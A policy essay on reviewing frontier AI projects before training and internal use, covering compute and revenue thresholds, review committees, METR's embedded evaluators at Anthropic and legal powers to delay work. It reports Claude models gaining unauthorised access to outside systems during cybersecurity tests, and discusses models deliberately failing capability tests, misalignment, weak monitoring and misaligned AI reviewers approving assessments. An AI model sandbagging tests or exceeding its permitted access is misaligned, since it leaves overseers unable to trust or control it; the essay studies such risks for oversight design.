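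The best argument for compute is that everyone can know the figure in advance. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) points out that a rule covering development has to identify a model before it exists, and that developers plan their compute carefully for technical and financial reasons. The hypothetical company with the four-month training run would know months ahead that it needed a review. A compute threshold also tends to select companies that can afford a review. In 2023 a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would have cost roughly $100 million or more in computing alone. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) adds that only a few companies could train frontier models, and only once or twice a year each, so the burden on the industry would be small.

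A regulator would need the developer's own records to check a model's training compute. Mayer Brown (2025) reports that EU guidelines accept any method of estimating compute that is accurate to within 30 percent. Outsiders can't get nearly that close. Epoch AI's *Models over 1e25 FLOP*, which runs to about mid-2025, lists 33 models above the EU threshold and another 22 that the research group could not rule out. Epoch AI's estimates of compute from models' test scores were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average.

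### Why a fixed threshold goes out of date

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. Suppose, for illustration, that the compute needed for a given dangerous ability falls by two-thirds each year. An ability that took 10²⁶ FLOP in 2026 would take about 10²⁵ in 2028, so a developer could build a model with that ability while staying well below New York's threshold.

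Meanwhile, companies are buying more and better chips, so more models cross any fixed compute threshold. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, forecasts 103 to 306 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028. Many of them will be unremarkable by then. A fixed threshold can therefore cover too many models while still missing dangerous ones.

The proposed corrections to the threshold go in opposite directions. Anderljung and colleagues suggested a formula that would lower it as methods improved, much as governments adjust sums of money for inflation. France and Germany want the EU to raise its threshold to ease the burden on their own companies, according to Bertuzzi (2025). The Commission can change the figure without a new law, but as of April 2026 it had not committed to doing so, according to Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold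 a looming test* (2026).

The right correction depends on the threshold's purpose. A threshold for identifying the most advanced models should rise as those models grow. Prior review, however, is meant to catch models that could seriously harm outsiders, so its threshold should fall as such models get cheaper, unless society gets better at defending itself. A falling threshold would eventually cover small companies and universities, so reviewers would need a quick way to clear models that evidence shows to be harmless.

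### Split runs and abilities added later

A developer might try to stay under a threshold by dividing a large training run into smaller ones. The simplest version of this doesn't work in the EU, where developers have to add up the compute for initial training, fine-tuning and generating artificial training data, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. A developer that distils a large model, by using it to train a smaller one, has to count the large model's compute too. The regulator can only enforce that rule if it knows which model the smaller one learned from.

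A training run divided between organisations is harder to deal with. One company could train a model to just below the threshold and publish it, and another could continue the training. Anderljung and colleagues suggested some minimal rules for publishing models that fall short of the threshold by a factor of ten or a hundred. The EU generally treats someone who modifies a model as responsible for a new one if the modification uses more than a third of the original compute. But fine-tuning typically uses less than 1 percent, according to Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), so someone could remove a model's safeguards with far less compute than that.

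Some gains in ability need no more training. A model may solve harder problems if it reasons for longer or makes many attempts and picks the best. Software that gives it tools, a memory and a way to work through long tasks can turn a modest chatbot into a capable agent. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, suggests that an ability needing 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers at once might need only 10²⁴ in one that uses more computation when it answers. These figures are illustrative, not measured, but even a tenfold reduction would take a model from New York's threshold of 10²⁶ to the EU's threshold of 10²⁵.

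Ansari found that none of the compute thresholds he compared in EU, US and UK rules counted computation after training. European developers must keep assessing a systemic-risk model throughout its life, so they should consider new tools and longer reasoning once the model is covered. But computation after training does not count towards the threshold that would bring a smaller model under those rules. Ansari still considers training compute useful for an initial screening, which seems right, though falling below the threshold does not show that a project is safe.

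### Money, capability and the purpose of the research

Governments have also tried financial thresholds. As first signed in December 2025, New York's RAISE Act applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on compute for frontier models. It also covered distilled models that cost more than $5 million in compute, according to Mondaq's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. In March 2026, New York replaced the spending test for large developers with an annual revenue threshold of $500 million, the same as California's, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

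A revenue threshold is easy to check and spares small businesses, but revenue has little to do with danger. A new laboratory with billions of dollars from investors but no revenue would escape the extra duties on large developers, even if it was training the most capable model in the world. Spending is more closely related to danger, but falling chip prices would weaken a spending threshold just as better methods weaken a compute threshold.

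A trigger based on capability would target the danger directly. Anderljung and colleagues considered letting an expert regulator keep a list of dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. The regulator could update the list as evidence came in, but might keep adding to it until ordinary work needed review. The larger problem is that in 2023 they knew of no rigorous way to tell in advance whether a planned model would have such an ability. They also considered exempting any model expected to perform worse than one already shown to be safe. But a planned model with less compute might still have better data or a new algorithm, and a regulator would need sensitive technical information to judge whether those improvements mattered.

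Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission publishes guidelines on general purpose AI obligations* explains that the EU defines "high-impact capabilities" as those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. This relative definition never goes out of date, but a model that can help someone make a weapon can drop out of the class just because competitors have moved ahead, even though it is as dangerous as before.

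Only a trigger based on the type of research could catch a small experiment with large consequences. Suppose three researchers at the hypothetical company test a method that might halve the cost of training. The experiment uses little compute and produces no dangerous model, yet every later training run could use the result. A regulator could list such work by its purpose, as the US government's 2026 policy on pathogens lists outcomes the government won't fund.

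Research that automates AI research is an obvious candidate for mandatory review because it could speed up everything else a developer does, but the category is already very broad. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that AI generated about 90 percent of the company's code, so a rule against unreviewed automation would cover almost all its work. A narrower rule might require review when a company first lets a model choose and run experiments without a person approving each one. A rule based on purpose also depends on what researchers write in their proposals, and it would miss unexpected results, as one did in research on bat coronaviruses.

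### Models already at work inside the company

Waiting until public release to require review is simpler, since a company can't sell a model in secret. The RAISE Act requires developers to publish a report on a new or substantially modified frontier model by the time they deploy it, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act enters into force*. But by then the company may have used the model internally for months.

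*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) explains why this period can be riskier than the months after launch. Companies often give their own researchers "helpful-only" models, which lack the training that makes public versions refuse harmful requests. An internal model may also be able to read private code, change experimental software and start training runs. If it helps design its successor, its mistakes could affect models the public later uses. Companies plan to use models this way. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, set a goal of an automated "AI research intern" by September 2026.

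Kwon and Casper compared the EU's rules, the California and New York laws and a proposed federal bill as they stood in January 2026, and found gaps in all four.

- **Coverage.** The federal bill allowed enforcement only after external release. The EU's rules appear to cover systems that a company puts into service for its own use, with a narrow exception for those built solely for scientific research, but the boundary is untested. California and New York explicitly cover internal use but do not define key terms such as "extensively".
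- **Timing.** A company may retrain an internal model or connect it to new tools at any time, without a launch to mark the change. The two states require summaries of internal use every quarter. In the EU, the developer itself judges whether a change is big enough to require a new assessment.
- **Information.** Customers, journalists and competitors notice problems with a public model, but regulators mostly learn about an internal one from its developer. Under the federal bill they could demand code and data, but only if they already knew which company to investigate.

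The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps inspectors at power plants, and drug companies submit their plans to the FDA before they test on people. Kwon and Casper's comparison of AI with these other dangerous industries is a strong argument for requiring review before a company uses an AI system internally.

But such a trigger could cover too much. Researchers run half-trained models all day to see how training is going, and a review each time would stop the work. Requiring review before a model gets specified powers, such as permission to change the company's main software or start large training runs, would be more practical. Engineers already have to grant these permissions deliberately, so the company would have a record for inspectors to check. However, a company could still grant many small permissions that together amounted to a large one.

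### Jordan's six levels of review

None of these triggers works well alone, and a scheme that combined several would need to match the depth of review to the danger. *Designing an Artificial Intelligence Research Review Committee* (Jordan, 2019) explains how to do this in more detail than earlier proposals for AI boards. Jordan considered biosafety committees the best model because they deal with the most uncertain science.

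Each institution would have a committee of at least seven members. They would bring expertise in designing and programming AI, and at least one would be a community member with no tie to the institution. As AI systems became more capable, another member would represent them. The committee would judge the risk of harm to people, animals, the environment and national security, but not a project's scientific methods or the overall value of AI research.

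Researchers would describe their team, the system, its expected risks and benefits, its network access and security, and their plans for publishing. They would also have to declare any potential for misuse. A public register would list projects, as registers of clinical trials do. The riskiest projects would also go to a federal committee, which Congress would have to authorise.

Jordan sorted AI systems into four risk groups by how badly they could interfere with human decision-making and welfare, and whether anyone knew how to prevent or correct the harm. Group 1 includes software that adjusts a game to its player, and group 2 includes autocorrect and diagnostic tools that could erode people's skills. Group 3 includes machines that people bond with emotionally, and group 4 includes a superintelligence that could copy itself beyond human control. A parallel set of groups for autonomous machines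 runs from robot vacuum cleaners to humanoid robots. The groups help determine the level of review.

| Review required | Risk groups | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Local and federal committees | 3 and 4 | Deploying a system that has no reliable off switch |
| Local committee, with federal advice on containment | 3 | Putting a self-replicating system on a loosely controlled network |
| Local committee and an IRB or animal committee, with federal advice before anyone takes part | 2 and 3 | Trying out a self-correcting algorithm on healthy volunteers |
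| Local approval before starting | 2 | Testing a new learning algorithm without human contact |
| Notice to the local committee | 1 | Taking apart an existing system in a course to see how it works |
| None | Exempt | Demonstrating an AI system in class, off the network |

A frontier scheme should keep two features of the design. Harmless work needs little or no paperwork, and the most dangerous work gets a second review from people outside the institution.

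The risk groups, however, have the same problem as Yampolskiy and Fox's test for general AI, because a single general-purpose model now belongs in at least two of them. Most of Jordan's examples involve testing or deploying a system. A large training run with no human participants looks most like the test of a new learning algorithm, which would need only local approval. The local committee also decides which projects to send to the federal committee, so a developer's own committee could keep a dangerous project from reaching federal review. The US review of enhanced pathogens had a similar weakness.

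### Judgment or a precise rule

Legislators can't update a list of dangerous projects as quickly as AI changes. Richard Korzekwa, a director of the research group AI Impacts, argued in an online discussion that regulation modelled on IRBs relies less on a careful definition of what is forbidden, because people use their judgment in applying the rules. A board could recognise that a new technique was worrying even if nobody had thought of it when the law was written. Korzekwa conceded that this only shifts the problem to the board, whose members still have to know what to look for.

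But judgment varies from one board to another, as it did among the 43 clinics that considered the same study. Jordan warned that vague definitions of risk can lead to "vastly different review demands", and proposed fixed risk groups partly for that reason. An AI company could also object, quite possibly with good reason, that a rival's lighter treatment was unfair.

Both arguments are sound, but they apply best to different decisions. Whether a company has to submit a project should depend on a precise rule, such as a deliberately low compute threshold, because a company that can decide for itself whether a vague rule applies will often decide that it doesn't. Judgment is better suited to deciding how closely to examine the project, especially if reviewers publish their reasons so that later reviewers can treat similar cases alike. The board would also need the power to call in a project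 that fell below every threshold, so that it could act when it recognised a new technique that the thresholds didn't cover.

### A screen for 10,000 experiments

Even a good screening rule will flag mostly harmless work if dangerous work is rare. Suppose, hypothetically, that developers run 10,000 experiments a year, of which 1 percent are dangerous. The rule catches 90 percent of the dangerous experiments and wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest. It would then flag 585 experiments, 495 of them harmless.

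| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 flagged experiments, about 15 percent, are dangerous. Harmless experiments outnumber dangerous ones by 99 to 1, so even a small error rate among them produces many false alarms. If each full review took an expert two weeks, the reviews would take 1,170 weeks of work a year, 990 of them spent on harmless experiments. Developers would have good reason to complain about the delay, but reviewing every experiment would take 17 times as much work.

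The screen also makes unreviewed work safer on average. About one in 940 of the experiments it clears is dangerous, compared with one in 100 before screening. But ten dangerous experiments still go ahead without review. That might be acceptable if the worst they could do is leak some private data, but not if one could start an epidemic. Reviewers will also make mistakes. If they recognised 80 percent of the dangerous experiments that reached them, they would identify 72, and 28 would go ahead, including the ten cleared by the screen.

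A more cautious screen would miss fewer dangerous experiments but create much more work for reviewers. Suppose it caught 98 of the 100 dangerous experiments but wrongly flagged 20 percent of the harmless ones. Reviewers would then have 2,078 cases, about three and a half times as many. The extra 1,493 cases would include eight more dangerous experiments, or one for nearly every 190 reviews. Whether the extra work is worthwhile depends on how much harm one experiment could do, which is what people disagree about most.

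Nobody knows what share of AI experiments is dangerous, and the results depend heavily on it. If the share were 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent, the original screen would flag nine dangerous experiments and about 500 harmless ones. Reviewers who saw a real danger in fewer than one case in fifty might stop looking carefully.

The example also assumes that developers answer the screening questions honestly. Random audits would help by discouraging false answers, though they would find few of the missed experiments. If inspectors checked 5 percent of the work that the screen had cleared, they would examine about 470 experiments and find a dangerous one roughly every two years. Audits could also show that the screen was missing far more than its designers expected, for example if inspectors found five dangerous experiments in one year.

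## Who would review, and what evidence they would need

Someone has to examine the projects that a screening rule flags. Reviewers need to understand unpublished research, have access to trade secrets, and be able to report bad news without losing a job or a client. People inside a company usually have the knowledge but not the freedom to report what they find, while outsiders can usually speak freely but lack the knowledge.

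### Four places to put the reviewers

Reviewers could work for the developer, a private firm the developer pays, an independent body with its own funding, or a government agency.

| | Inside the developer | Private firm paid by the developer | Independent body | Government agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment | Executives or directors choose | The developer picks the firm | Trustees or a selection committee choose | Officials choose under public rules |
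| Pay | Salary, often with shares | Fees | Donations, an endowment or an industry levy | Taxes or an industry levy |
| Expertise | Best on the company's own models | Good if there is enough business | Good, but few people | Hard to hire at civil service pay |
| Access to models and secrets | Nearly complete | Whatever the contract allows | Whatever the developer allows, unless a law requires more | Whatever the law lets officials demand |
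| Security | Secrets stay in the company | More people to vet | More people to vet | Can use security clearances, but holds many companies' secrets in one place |
| Appeals | To executives or directors | The developer can hire another firm | To a separate panel, if there is one | To a tribunal or court |
| Shared precedents | One company's cases only | Usually confidential | Possible across companies | Possible, and later reviewers may have to follow them |

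A developer that chooses and pays its own reviewer can replace a strict one, just as a drug company can take a rejected study to another commercial IRB. A government could keep private reviewers but assign them to developers and pay them from a levy on the industry. Employees who act as reviewers have a different conflict of interest, since many own shares that will be worth more if the next model succeeds.

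Anyone who hears an appeal needs the same access as the original reviewers, or they will have to take one side's word for the facts. Under China's rules, a company appeals to the committee that refused its project, which is quick but unlikely to reverse many refusals. Sharing precedents is difficult because the decisions would contain trade secrets. A body that reviews several developers could keep the full decisions in a library for its reviewers and publish shorter versions.

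*How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) compares internal and external boards for companies that want to set one up voluntarily. Members of an internal board can get information more easily, but managers can disband the board, and members who argue against a popular project have little protection. An external board is a separate legal entity, so a contract can oblige the company to follow its decisions. If the company ignores a decision, the worst legal consequence is liability for breach of contract, which it might accept for the sake of a valuable model.

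### Two company boards that failed

In March 2019 Google announced a council of eight outside experts to advise it on AI. They were to meet four times that year and publish a summary of their discussions. One member was Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition to remove her because of her record on transgender rights. Another member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, resigned, saying he didn't believe the council was the right forum for him to work on AI ethics. Google shut it down about a week after the announcement.

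Schuett and colleagues attribute the failure of Google's council partly to the appointments. They suggest that a special committee with enough time and expertise should usually choose a board's first members. Such a committee might have saved the council, but a group that met four times a year and had no power over any product would probably have had little effect on the company's research.

Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, had a board for three years. It paid each of the 11 members $5,000 a year, plus $5,000 for each meeting they attended, normally two a year. In June 2022, without consulting the board, Axon announced plans to put drones armed with Tasers in schools. Weeks earlier, most members had advised against even a small police trial of such drones. Nine of the 11 resigned, and Axon paused the project.

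Axon's fees evidently did not stop the members from speaking out. The greater weakness was that the company could announce a product without asking them. Their best way to stop it was then to resign, which they could do only once. Axon's next council gives feedback on a limited number of products.

Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on whether posts may stay on Facebook and Instagram, is much better protected. Meta pays several years in advance into a trust that funds the board, and it has agreed to follow the board's rulings on individual posts. In 2023 the board had 22 members and a budget of $20 million a year, and it was the only ethics board Schuett and colleagues found that could make binding decisions. But its job is easier than reviewing a model. Members can read the disputed post themselves, and Meta loses little if they order it to restore one. A board that could cancel a training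 run might cost a developer billions of dollars, so few developers are likely to create one unless the law requires it.

### The committees that developers have now

Leading developers leave most safety decisions to their own people. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a Safety Advisory Group appointed by the company's leaders does the first review. The group studies test results and proposed safeguards, then makes a recommendation to the leaders, who decide. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the process and can delay a release.

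Google DeepMind has a Responsibility and Safety Council that reviews projects and an AGI Safety Council that focuses on extreme risks. In September 2025 the company said it would extend its safety reviews beyond public launches to large internal deployments of models that could greatly speed up AI research. Anthropic created the post of Responsible Scaling Officer in 2023. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes a section on how the company reviews a model before staff start using it.

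These reviewers can see almost everything and act within days, and OpenAI's directors have real authority. But an employee who keeps recommending delay depends on the patience of executives who want to release the model. Internal reviewers would be harder to ignore if companies published what they write. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, for example, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) assessed whether the company's models might act against their developers' wishes and contribute to a catastrophe. They judged the risk "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic published the report with a review by two other employees and another by METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models.

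Internal committees apply the company's own *safety framework*, the published rules on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. The company can rewrite these rules. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recounts an exchange in which the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin complained that the third version of Anthropic's framework had dropped a commitment to slow down or stop on its own if the company could not give enough assurance about the risks. Anthropic's Dario Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility.

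Outside reviewers cannot hold a company to a standard that it can change during the review, even though wanting that flexibility is reasonable when nobody knows which tests will matter next year. The reviewers would need a standard set by someone else, or at least a rule that the version in force at the start of a project applies until the end.

### Outsiders with an employee's access

In September 2026 Amodei proposed that every frontier company give a team of outside evaluators the same kind of ongoing access an employee has. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine training methods as well as finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks, and said Anthropic would start without waiting for its competitors. Anthropic also signed a White House accord in which AI companies pledged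 to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had begun to receive this access. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the six evaluators work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. Anthropic says that evaluators should understand how tests of frontier models can go wrong, hold no shares in the company they evaluate, and not depend on it financially or operationally. It is also working with two other evaluators, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

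Boero (2026) emphasises in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that METR can publish its conclusions without a company veto. But Anthropic can make METR remove certain sensitive information, so the public may see the conclusions without the evidence for them.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers no, arguing that METR has too few staff, too little independence, and no authority that Anthropic cannot take away. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks that an accountant with similar ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

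Gyges is right about authority, since Anthropic can end METR's access, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its supervisors. METR's independence is harder to judge. It has publicly criticised Anthropic's safety evidence several times, which a captured reviewer would be unlikely to do, but friendship may still affect what evaluators accept without checking. A law could borrow rules from accounting, such as a waiting period before an evaluator may take a job with a developer, but rules as strict as those for accountants might exclude almost everyone qualified to do the work.

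Outside review can help even before the reviewers start. In July 2026 Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet connection, but a setup mistake had connected them to the real internet. Staff had found the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed some transcripts, including one or more containing a fourth incident, which staff found in August while gathering material for METR.

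An outside partner had built the tests in all four cases. Reviewers who test dangerous abilities therefore need their own containment and protection against leaks, or they may cause the third-party harm they are supposed to prevent. Another risk, according to Schuett and colleagues, is that a company's other teams will assess dangers less thoroughly if they rely on a board to do it.

### What tests can show, and when

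EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, says reviewers need good tests as well as access. Before training, they have no model to test. The hypothetical company with the four-month training run could show them results from its previous model and from small trial versions of the new one. But an ability may appear only in the full-size model, and Anthropic lists the possibility of sudden changes with scale among the limitations of its risk assessment.

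The reviewers could approve the project in stages. They might rely on forecasts to approve the start of training, test a copy of the model halfway through, and test it again before the company's researchers begin to use it. The evidence would improve at each stage, but the reviewers could prevent less, because the company would already have a partly trained model that somebody could steal and a large investment to recover.

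In a typical capability test, evaluators give a model a difficult task, let it use tools such as a browser or a program for running code, and score the result. If the model succeeds, it has the ability. A failure is less informative, because the evaluators may have given the model poor instructions or too little time. A model that recognises the test might also fail on purpose.

Evaluators may also run out of tasks that are hard enough. Before Anthropic deployed Claude Mythos 5, METR (2026) tested the model on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. It completed some that no public model had managed in METR's earlier tests, and METR could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR also saw the model misread subtle instructions and, in an open-ended research task, focus on the wrong measures of success. METR also considered the trend in earlier models and a little private information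 from Anthropic, and concluded that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

That conclusion seems reasonable, but it depended more on judgment than on a score. Anthropic has a similar problem. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post on computer security, the company's best task-based tests of automated research are *saturated*, meaning that models now do so well on them that the scores are little help in judging how much further the models' abilities go.

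Some of METR's confidence about earlier models came from what happened after their release. In February 2026 Anthropic argued, partly from a staff survey, that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. METR (2026) objected that the sample was too small and the answer options too coarse, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone, but accepted it because of evidence that appeared after the release, including METR's own test results and the lack of public reports that the model had automated research in any key field. Similarly, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) based some of its confidence in the same model on weeks of public use without a major incident.

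A board that had to decide before training, or even before release, would have no such record. It could partly make up for this by asking for the company's internal criticism, because a company's own sceptics often know best where its argument is weak. For its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR received unpublished material that included an internal review.

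### METR's review of a risk report

A *risk report* combines test results with other evidence to argue that the remaining danger is acceptable. Anthropic's August 2026 report is 186 pages long and covers February to July. Much of it is about *misalignment*, meaning that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend.

Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to be good at doing harm in secret. It considers the misalignment it knows about unlikely to cause much harm, and thinks it very unlikely that it has missed severe misalignment affecting most of a model's behaviour. If some of this is wrong, it argues, monitoring and other safeguards may still prevent a catastrophe. Anthropic rated the overall risk "low", up from "very low" in its previous report.

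Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They called their October review "relatively lightweight". They worked only from the internal version of the report, without the access that METR's embedded team later received. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, but redacted nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions.

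The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but they thought so mainly because the models were not capable enough to do catastrophic harm, not because of Anthropic's alignment training or safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

The argument that a model is too limited to do serious harm gets weaker as models become more capable. If the next model could do such harm, Anthropic would have to rely on evidence about the model's aims and on monitoring, which METR had found least convincing. A board should therefore record both its verdict and the arguments behind it, so that the next reviewers can check whether those arguments still hold.

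Anthropic also left some examples out of the public report. Those examples led Jurkovic and colleagues to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so a careful outsider would probably have trusted the monitoring too much. Withholding such details can be reasonable, since describing a gap may help somebody exploit it. But only a reviewer who has read both versions can say whether the missing passages would change a reader's mind.

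Even a complete report contains only what the company knows. According to the same blog post on the August report, the classifiers, programs that detect dangerous requests, had an eleven-month gap that Anthropic did not notice at the time. Reviewers could not have found it by reading documents alone, but regular tests of the classifiers might have revealed it. Schuett and colleagues add that a company may hide important information in long documents, intentionally or not, and recommend that boards cross-check several sources, including trusted employees.

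METR saw much more evidence for its next assessment, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but could publish less of it. METR could state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, explaining that it could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose how far its findings depended on redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and even with access to it, neither METR nor Anthropic's own researchers were sure how to put it together.

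*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) shows how much wording can matter. In its public report, Anthropic described a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought the real figure could plausibly be higher, though it considered its estimate more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Both phrases describe 1.97 accurately, but "not yet" suggests a comfortable margin below two.

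In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed an early warning threshold for automated research. If crossing such a threshold meant that work had to stop, Anthropic would be deciding a close case in which it had a great deal to lose. The public could not check that decision from the published wording, so someone outside the company would have to make the decision, using the full figures.

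Such figures would also be easier to interpret if reviewers could compare companies. METR tried this in a pilot assessment of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March 2026. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, none of the redacted information was important to its conclusions. Companies can therefore allow a fairly open review, at least when the evidence does not reveal how they do their research so quickly.

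### How many reviewers it would take

The number of reviewers needed depends mostly on how many projects need review and how long each review takes. Suppose six developers each submit six major projects a year, such as large training runs or plans to give an internal model new powers, and five people spend eight weeks reviewing each project. Each review then takes 40 reviewer-weeks. If each reviewer has 40 weeks a year for reviews after holidays and training, each company needs six reviewers, the same number that METR has at Anthropic, and all six companies together need 36.

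Smaller projects would add to this. The invented screen from the previous section flagged 585 of 10,000 experiments, and reviewing these at two weeks each would take another 1,170 reviewer-weeks. The total depends heavily on the screen and the number of experiments.

| Assumption | Weeks on major projects | Weeks on smaller projects | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original screen, 10,000 experiments | 1,440 | 1,170 | 65 |
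| More cautious screen, 10,000 experiments | 1,440 | 4,156 | 140 |
| Original screen, 100,000 experiments | 1,440 | 11,700 | 329 |

Lawyers, security staff and inspectors might add another 50%, bringing the lowest estimate to nearly 100 people. In 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff, and the European Commission's AI Office had about 125 employees, including many lawyers and policy specialists. Either has enough people for the lowest estimate but not the highest, and both already have other work.

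Finding qualified reviewers would be harder than paying them. At $500,000 per person, a staff of 100 would cost $50 million a year, about half the computing cost of one training run at New York's threshold at 2023 prices. Schuett and colleagues expected few qualified candidates to be willing to work full-time on a board, because the expertise is scarce and they have other opportunities. Developers also want to hire many of the same people.

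AI could do much of the reading. After Anthropic found the fourth cybersecurity incident, it scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged ones. At one transcript a minute, 40 hours a week and 40 weeks a year, a person would need about 96 years to read the flagged ones. Claude identified the four known incidents and found no others of similar severity. However, the first search had also relied on an AI agent, and it missed one of the four.

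If reading took up 60 percent of reviewers' time and AI made it ten times faster, reviews would take 46 percent as long, and 30 people could do the work of 65. If AI also helped developers start three times as many projects, the board would need 90 people. People would still have to decide what ambiguous evidence means, and METR's experience at Anthropic suggests that this will remain slow.

AI reviewers would also have problems with independence. Anthropic's August report includes Claude's review of the report's misalignment assessment. Such a review can catch mistakes with little effort, but a misaligned model would have a reason to approve the assessment, and even a well-behaved one might share blind spots with the model under review. A board could use several developers' models to check one another's work and have people recheck a random sample. It would have to run those models on its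 own computers, because no developer would send its secrets to a competitor.

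## Legal power to delay or stop a project

Reviewers who conclude that a training run is too dangerous can do only what a law or a contract allows. For example, METR's team at Anthropic can publish a warning, but it can't make the company wait. A legislature could give reviewers much more power.

| Power, weakest first | Effect on a developer spending its own money | What makes it work | Existing example |
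|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | May ignore the reviewers | Publishing the advice, so that ignoring it is embarrassing | Voluntary model testing by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) |
| Duty to disclose | Must study the risks and report them, then may go ahead | Fines for false or missing reports, and officials who check them | California's and New York's AI laws |
| Condition of funding | None, unless it wants public money, contracts or computing | Loss of the money | NIH's biosafety rules |
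| Waiting period | Must give notice and wait a fixed time | Fines for starting early, and a power to act on what officials learn | US rules on clinical trials and large mergers |
| Approval regulation | May not start until the regulator agrees | Inspections, court orders, and a power to withdraw permission | US licensing of aircraft, drugs and reactors |

A funding condition could still affect a private developer that sells to the government. OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint for a federal law includes a "procurement gate", according to *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026). But a company that earned most of its money from private customers could give up its government business.

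AI proposals rarely mention waiting periods, although other industries have long used them. A company that wants to test a new drug on people in the United States sends its plan to the FDA and may start 30 days later unless the agency orders a hold. This means the agency can't block a trial simply by being slow, but an overworked agency may let through a plan that nobody has read carefully.

OpenAI's blueprint proposes a similar process for releases. CAISI would have to evaluate each frontier model first, but it couldn't block a release, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. Khan points out that the requirement would be only as effective as CAISI's capacity to keep up. CAISI would also lack the FDA's power to order a hold, so officials who found a serious danger on day 29 would have to persuade the company to wait or find another law to use.

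*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) looks at how the US government licenses aircraft, drugs and nuclear reactors as examples of approval regulation. The reactor rules fit AI best because they separate permission to build from permission to operate. The hypothetical company with the four-month training run would need one permit to train its model and another to use it. As in any staged review, the second decision would be better informed, but a refusal at that stage would cost more.

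### Why publishing research has more protection than releasing a model

American courts distrust laws that make people get permission before they speak. Lawyers call this a *prior restraint*, and it usually violates the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Mark and Scher compare approval regulation for AI models with classification, which would make some AI research secret. Both policies might count as prior restraints. Mark and Scher support both, and Scher works at MIRI, so their doubts about classification carry some weight.

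The closest precedent for classification is the Atomic Energy Act, which Congress passed in 1946 and extended in 1954 to cover the design of nuclear weapons. Under the Act, information about how to design, make or use these weapons is "born secret", even if a private researcher with no government ties works it out. To enforce such a rule against someone who wants to publish, the government must seek a court order. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing a secret history of the Vietnam War. Mark and Scher read the case as requiring the government to show that publication will surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage.

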